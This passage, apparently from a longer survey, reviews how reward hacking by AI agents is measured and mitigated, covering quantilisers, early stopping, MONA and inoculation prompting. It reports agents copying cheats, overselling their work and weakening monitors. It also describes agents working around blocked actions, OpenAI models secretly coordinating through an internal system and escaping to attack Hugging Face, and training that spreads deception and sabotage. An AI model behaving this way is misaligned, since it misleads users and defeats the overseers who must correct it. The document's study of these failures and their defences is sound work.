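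In experiments where Vaid changed only the cheat's label in the record, most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record. Of these agents, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen only an empty record.

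Because Vaid controlled what the agents saw and registered the experiments in advance, this is good evidence that exposure caused the cheating. The cheating rates may be unusually high, though. In one experiment, Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and a third of them cheated in the first round with no example to copy. That instruction may have suggested that only passing the tests mattered.

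Even when single agents very rarely cheat, a large group gives an exploit many chances to start spreading. If each agent had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, a group of 256 would contain at least one cheating agent 87 per cent of the time. In Vaid's networks of that size, 44 per cent of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved a group of this kind. Faisal describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive a benchmark's scoring program. Testing one agent alone could not have shown how the agents would influence one another.

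### Reports from ordinary use

Records of real work avoid some of these problems, because the people using the agents are not trying to test them. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied about 8,600 coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own staff. Zhang used a language model to search the sessions for two kinds of behaviour. *Overselling* meant giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supported, such as reporting that all tests had been converted after deleting one that would not work. *Monitor evasion* meant weakening a check on the agent's work without permission.

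| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Overselling is an exploit when user satisfaction is used to measure whether work is finished. These rates include only blatant cases or those with serious consequences. To reduce false alarms, the researchers had a second language model argue against each severe verdict while they developed the judge's instructions.

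The large difference between the two collections shows how much a rate depends on whose sessions are included. Agents can't evade a review process in sessions that don't have one. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* notes that one SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases, possibly because that user had written explicit rules for reviewing code. There were about 95 such cases, so without that user the rate would have been roughly 1 per cent. That user's agents may have behaved no worse than other users' agents but had more rules to break.

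The judge may have missed some cases where an agent left something out, because these were hard to detect without checking the whole session. Some users also seemed content for an agent to skip the usual checks, so skipping them may have served those users' goals. The results can't be used to rank models, because people chose different models for different work.

A collection of user complaints is even harder to interpret. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving and describes them as "Reports, not verified events". Its automatic classifier labelled only 217 of them (6 per cent) as reward hacking. The most common label was overeagerness, with 1,566 reports. The classifier rated 79 per cent of all the incidents as negligible or minor, and 3.4 per cent as severe.

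The 6 per cent is a share of complaints, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without a problem. People also complain only about what they notice, and they are more likely to notice that an agent has deleted a database than that it has weakened a test, so the collection probably understates how common exploits are relative to other failures. The published reports come from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, whose users are far more technical than most people. A rise in reports from one month to the next could be due to worse behaviour, more users or more interest in the subject.

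The collection can't establish how often a failure happens, however many reports it contains. It is still useful for discovering kinds of failure that no benchmark covers, because a single well-documented report can establish that a failure happens.

### When the measured rate falls

Measured cheating rates often fall from one model to the next. Gray Swan's test detected cheating in 14.1 per cent of runs with Claude Opus 5 and 4.1 per cent with Claude Opus 5.5. The obvious explanation is that the newer model cheats less, but the detector could also be missing more of the cheating.

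Let *p* be the share of runs in which a model uses an exploit, and *d* the share of those exploits that the detector catches. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rate is *p* × *d*. Suppose the detector caught 90 per cent of Opus 5's exploits, so that the true rate was 15.7 per cent. If Opus 5.5 cheated just as often, the detector would have to catch only 26 per cent of its exploits to give the measured rate of 4.1 per cent. A drop that large in the detection rate is possible, as Google's accident shows, but there is no specific evidence of it here. More probably, Opus 5.5 cheats less on these scenarios, though the sample is too small to show precisely how much less.

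False alarms matter more as cheating becomes rarer. If a model cheated in 0.5 per cent of runs and the judge wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of the honest ones, about half of the flagged runs would be honest. Even a model that never cheated would have a measured rate of about 0.5 per cent, and small differences between the best models would mean very little.

The total number of exploits can also rise when the rate really falls. If people ran Opus 5 a million times and Opus 5.5 ten million times on similar tasks, the number of runs with an exploit would rise from 141,000 to 410,000. People may also give the newer model harder work, where exploits are often more common.

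The difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is useful to someone choosing a model for routine work like Gray Swan's scenarios, whatever the models' reasons for behaving as they do. The rates are much less informative about hard and unfamiliar problems. Evaluators can count only the exploits they recognise, so they choose tasks where they can recognise them. When nobody can tell whether a new kind of solution is good, evaluators can't reliably judge whether to count it as an exploit.

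## Ways to limit the divergence

Some remedies limit how far training or selection can push a score, which leaves less opportunity to find solutions that score well without serving the goal. These remedies do not require anyone to recognise an exploit. Others make the measure harder to exploit, or change what a model learns from exploiting it. All of them require some knowledge of the goal, the measure or the system, which people have least of on hard and unfamiliar problems.

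### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Developers usually apply a KL penalty in training, which keeps a language model close to its original behaviour. The penalty is meant to stop strong optimisation from pushing the model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. On such outputs, the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality, according to a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

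The penalty discourages unexpected solutions as much as exploits, because it depends only on how unusual an output is for the original model. Suppose the original model produces an honest solution once in a million attempts and an exploit once in 10,000, and both earn the full reward. Training with the penalty multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so exploits still outnumber honest solutions by 100 to 1, however strong the penalty is. Weakening the penalty makes both more common. The penalty is more useful on tasks the original model can already do fairly well, where a small change in behaviour is enough.

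### Stopping early

A developer who can measure performance on the goal can stop training when it starts to fall, as Gao and colleagues could have done at the peak of their curves. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues derive a stopping rule for developers who can't measure that performance but can estimate how wrong the proxy might be.

The rule comes from geometry. Each policy can be represented as a point on the floor of a room, with its position set by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. At each wall, the frequency of some action has dropped to zero. The proxy rises fastest towards the north, and the goal rises fastest in a different direction, say 40 degrees west of north. Training starts in the middle of the room, with random behaviour, and moves north. The goal rises as well, because north is less than 90 degrees from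 the direction in which the goal rises fastest.

When the path reaches a wall, training can still raise the proxy by following the wall in whichever direction leads partly north. If the wall runs 30 degrees east of north, the path is then 70 degrees from the goal's best direction, and the goal keeps rising slowly. If the wall runs 60 degrees east of north, the path is 100 degrees from that direction, so the goal falls while the proxy still rises at half its original rate.

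A developer doesn't know on which side of north the goal lies. But if the goal is at most 40 degrees from the proxy, the developer can stop as soon as the proxy's gain per step of a fixed length drops below 64 per cent of its original rate (the sine of 40 degrees is 0.64). Until then, the score on any goal within 40 degrees of the proxy can't fall. If the proxy is at most 10 degrees off, training can continue until the rate drops below 17 per cent. Real policies need many more than two dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

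Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, where they knew the true reward. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, but it never fell when they used the rule. Stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world.

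The 19.3 per cent figure helps to explain the reward lost by stopping early. In the other four cases out of five there was no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward. In the room, if the goal lay 40 degrees east of north, sliding along the second wall would have brought quick progress towards it. The figure is not an estimate for real measures, because the researchers made their proxies by blending the true reward with a random one and counted drops of any size. They recommend stopping early mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

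The guarantee also fails if the assumed angle is too small. A developer who believed the proxy was at most 10 degrees off, when it was 40, would move along the second wall and do worse on the goal. The researchers suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expensive expert judgements, but neither method has a track record on new kinds of problem. They also suggest using the stopping point as a signal to collect more information about the goal and then continue optimising. This seems a better use of the rule on hard problems, where the best solutions may lie well beyond the first safe stopping point.

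### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to limit how hard a system optimises. Taylor's abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with a goal that does not penalise causing a crash. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action will cause a crash if that makes the most money.

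Taylor's alternative, the *quantiliser*, starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the trades that human professionals make. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 0.01, it picks from the top 1 per cent.

This limits the harm a quantiliser can do. Picking from the top fraction *q* of actions makes any action at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, or 100 times as likely for the top 1 per cent. If the trusted distribution has an expected harm of *c*, and harm is never negative, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most *c*/*q*. For example, if a disaster counts as a harm of 1 and anything else as 0, and professionals cause a disaster in one trade out of 1,000, then *c* is 0.001. With *q* at 0.01, the chance of a disaster is at most 10 per cent, and it reaches 10 per cent only if every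 disastrous trade is among the top 1 per cent by profit.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to inspect the individual actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to choosing at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe. The paper also raises the question of how to estimate *c*. A record of about 3,000 trades without a disaster would be enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that *c* is below 0.001, but no such record exists for a new kind of action.

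The bound is weaker for hard problems, even when people know *c* exactly. Suppose that only one in 10,000 actions from the trusted distribution solves the problem and that these solutions score highest.

| Fraction *q* | Chance of a solution | Highest possible chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 100% |

The bound guarantees nothing in the last two rows. Below 100 per cent, the bound is ten times the chance of a solution, because disasters are ten times as common as solutions in the trusted distribution. A smaller *q* raises both figures, so no choice of *q* improves the trade-off. On an easier problem, where half of the trusted actions are solutions, setting *q* to 0.5 would guarantee a solution with at most a 0.2 per cent chance of a disaster.

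Long tasks are harder because the risk accumulates. If an agent makes ten independent choices, each with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 65 per cent. The agent could instead choose once among complete plans, but people would need a trusted distribution of such plans, and a plan that solves a hard problem may be extremely rare in it.

### Allowing for error in the measure

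A designer who knows that a proxy is only partly right can look for a policy that does well under every goal the proxy might stand for. Laidlaw and colleagues formalise this idea by assuming that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r* in the situations that a reference policy, such as current practice, reaches. Their method penalises a new policy for reaching different situations. This is stricter than comparing actions one at a time, because a single unusual action can lead to very different situations, as when one turn of the wheel puts a driver on another road.

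Liu and colleagues go further and train against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Let *g* be the gain in the proxy over the reference policy, and let *D* measure how far the new policy's situations and actions differ from the old ones (the chi-squared divergence). If *r* is correct,

gain in true reward ≥ *r* × *g* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*D* − *g*²),

with both gains in standard deviations. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the proxy gains one standard deviation. If *D* is 1.5, the true reward must gain at least 0.38. If *D* is 5, the formula allows a loss of up to 0.4, so the same proxy score no longer guarantees an improvement.

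The formula also shows how much correlation is needed to guarantee improvement under strong selection. In a single-step task with normally distributed proxy scores, a new policy that chooses only from the top-scoring half of the reference policy's actions is guaranteed to improve only if the correlation is above 0.60. The threshold rises to 0.81 for the top tenth, 0.96 for the top hundredth and 0.994 for the top thousandth. Selection will often help at lower correlations too, but only if the real goal is more favourable than the worst case consistent with that correlation.

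In five simulated environments, the method of Liu and colleagues had better worst-case results than the earlier one. Its average reward was also higher and varied less over a wide range of correlations, which is more informative because the method was designed to improve the worst case. The researchers also developed a version for goals that are weighted sums of known features. It shows which features would do the most damage if the proxy had them wrong. Designers can then check those features, but the method cannot identify any they have not listed.

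The guarantee holds only if the new policy takes no actions that the reference policy never takes. For any other actions, the correlation gives no information, and there is no limit to how low the reward could be. This is a severe restriction on unsolved problems, because solving them usually requires something that current practice does not include.

Another approach reduces the weight of rewards that look uncertain. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) trains several estimators of an action's value and collects several ratings of it, then discounts the reward when the estimates or the ratings disagree. In a simplified version, the score is the average estimate minus the standard deviation. An action with estimates of 5, 5 and 5 scores 5. One with estimates of 2, 6 and 13 has a higher average, 7, but scores only 1.4, so the agent chooses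 the first.

Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer cases of reward hacking than with standard methods, but that figure comes from small grid worlds with ratings from simulated annotators. The method also assumes that the proxy's error grows with the measured disagreement. If all three estimators had learned that longer answers are better, they might all give a padded answer 9, and the discount would leave it in first place. Similarly, most of the experts who approved the heart drugs accepted the same wrong measure. Disagreement is a useful warning, but estimators or experts who agree on an unfamiliar problem may all be making the same mistake.

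### Closing off exploits

The most direct remedy is to find an exploit and remove it. Thaman ran the same tasks in an ordinary environment and a hardened one. The hardened version moved grading files out of the agents' reach, protected the files that affected scoring, rejected badly formed answers, checked each step and randomised intermediate results. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, a relative reduction of 87.7 per cent. Protecting the scoring system had the largest effect of any single change (41.5 per cent), followed by restricting access to files (36.9 per cent).

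Hardening barely reduced the share of tasks that agents completed, from 83.2 per cent to 82.8 per cent. When o3 could no longer open the folder from which it had copied the answers to the log search, it solved the task legitimately. The changes were technically simple, but public benchmarks rarely include them.

The remaining 0.8 per cent covers only exploits that Thaman's detection rules recognise. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no missed exploits, but a sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of almost 6 per cent among such runs. Thaman calls the published rates lower bounds and expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

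Harder problems can also cancel the benefit. A reduction of 87.7 per cent makes exploits about eight times rarer. If people then give the model harder problems and honest solutions also become eight times rarer, exploits make up about the same share of successes as before.

Some agents look for a workaround when an action is blocked. The Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's open models, reported in 2026 that after it blocked certain actions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, agents tried other commands to get around the block. Rogero describes this and several similar cases. On a web-search benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking, then looked for the encoded answers and tried to decode them. It succeeded twice and failed sixteen times, so the encoding helped but was not secure.

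In a more serious case, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months during training, first to pass messages and later with administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It removed the models' access and patched the weaknesses they had used, but continued the training. Within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system, and shortly afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Rogero argues that training had by then reinforced the models' habit of searching for exploits together, which patching individual weaknesses does not remove.

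Hardening is still worthwhile when the exploits are separate from the task and easy to list, such as an answer file left in the wrong folder. It requires people to foresee each exploit, or at least notice it after its first use. A scoring rule that omits part of the goal needs a different fix, because an agent can exploit it without touching any protected files.

### Rewarding steps instead of outcomes

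Many exploits take several steps, and the early steps earn a reward only because of what happens later. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded if the program passes. The program might pass thorough tests 60 per cent of the time and weak tests 99 per cent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning will make the agent more likely to write weak tests, even if nobody has noticed that this is possible.

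MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), which Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, breaks the link between a step's reward and the later outcome. An overseer scores each step when the agent takes it, according to how useful it looks for the whole task. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.8 and weak ones 0.2, training strengthens thorough testing, even if weak tests would have been easier to pass. The overseer doesn't need to know that an exploit exists, as long as it doesn't approve of the step that prepares it.

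Karwowski and colleagues provide some separate support, as they found that true reward fell less when agents gave little weight to the future. A common way to make an agent short-sighted is to multiply a reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps 90 per cent of its value, and with 0.5 it keeps 0.1 per cent. At 0.5, an agent has almost no reason to prepare either an exploit or an honest solution ten steps ahead. MONA is meant to restore the lost foresight through the overseer's judgement.

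The method is limited mainly by the overseer's judgement. An overseer who fails to see the value of a good step will not approve it, and the agent will not learn to take it. Deep Blue's programmers could not have trained it to beat Kasparov by approving only the moves whose purpose they understood. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, an overseer who approved each step that brought the robot closer to the exit would have led it into the same dead ends as goal search did.

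Approval is also a proxy. A model can still flatter the overseer or hide a fault within a single step, and MONA does not prevent exploits that fit inside one step. It works best on long tasks made of steps that people can judge, such as ordinary software work. Developers can also let rewards count over a few steps, which allows some surprising solutions but also some short exploits.

### Changing what a model learns from exploits

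Telling a model not to cheat is easy, but the results vary. In a table from METR that Rogero reproduces, a model exploited a task in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80 per cent, and the rate was 95 per cent with a prompt asking for methods that the designer likely intended. By contrast, GPT-5 almost stopped exploiting one set of impossible tasks when the prompt told it to halt and report faulty tests. This instruction may have worked better because it gave the model something else to do.

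The habits a model picks up in training can matter more than any one exploit. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). According to Rogero, they found that learning to use exploits drastically increased other misconduct, including deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

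The model may learn to treat its evaluator as something separate from the task, a strategy that would carry over to any evaluator. Wang and colleagues favour this explanation. Alternatively, a model rewarded for breaking rules may become more willing to break rules in general.

In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that it is allowed to use exploits. The model may then exploit the measure as often as before, or more often, but it is following instructions, and the habit spreads less to other misconduct. This effect fits the second explanation better, because permission should make little difference if skill at exploiting evaluators were the whole cause. Developers can also see where their measures are weak, because the model has no reason to avoid the exploits.

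Rogero calls this approach more successful than training on human feedback, but notes that researchers poorly understand why it works. *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński and colleagues, April 2026) reports that common interventions of this kind can hide misconduct, which then reappears when particular contexts trigger it. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend inoculation as one of several layers of defence.

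Inoculation limits how much an exploit harms the rest of the model's behaviour, which is valuable when developers can't find every exploit. But even if it worked perfectly, it would not close the gap between a measure and its goal. A model that has learned to pass tests by editing them with permission has still not learned to write the program, so developers need another way to teach the task itself.

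A model's learned habits can also spread to later models. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI traced this to a reward model for a "nerdy" personality, which happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train new models, which mentioned the creatures too. The goblins were harmless and easy to spot, but a habit of quietly weakening tests could spread the same way. Developers who reuse a model's outputs therefore have to check both its scores and how it earned them.

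### Narrower tasks

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) proposes simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains. Developers now adjust the whole of one large model to score well on coding, then on legal work, then on mathematics. Acemoglu suspects that each round adds abilities but may distort the model's behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody can foresee, which he calls "distorted intelligence".

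Acemoglu's main example is the attack on Hugging Face. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Both conditions made exploits more common in controlled experiments, so the incident supports the view that the agents were pursuing a narrow score. It is weaker evidence that training on many different tasks caused the behaviour, and Acemoglu accepts that the models are too complex and opaque for anyone to be sure.

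Confining a system to a narrow domain has a clear advantage when it limits what the system can do. A legal assistant that can only draft text for a lawyer to read cannot attack another company's servers, just as a chess program cannot knock over the board. A narrow domain also makes it easier to collect cases in which people have compared the measure with the goal.

Simplicity is a more doubtful advantage, because a simpler metric usually leaves more out. Sahoo and Shenk's legal model had a narrow task and a very simple reward, yet it mostly stopped answering the questions. A metric has to be both simple and hard to game, and these requirements often conflict. For example, whether a program passes ten particular tests is a simpler measure than whether it works, but it is much easier to game.

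In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026), also an economist, objects that the proposal amounts to "walls on use" and is "basically anti-experimentation". He thinks most current uses of AI would never have appeared under such rules. He would rather deal with problems after they occur, as people have learned to do with one another's faults. He also argues that distorted intelligence is not an alternative to superintelligence, since a system could be both distorted and superintelligent.

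The objection has some force for hard problems. In mathematics, AI solved two very different problems with a technique that borrows an object from another field, and a model confined to one field might never have tried it. Dealing with problems afterwards also works well when the harm is visible and reversible, as when an assistant files a document in the wrong place. It would have worked badly for the heart drugs, because only a randomised trial revealed their harm.
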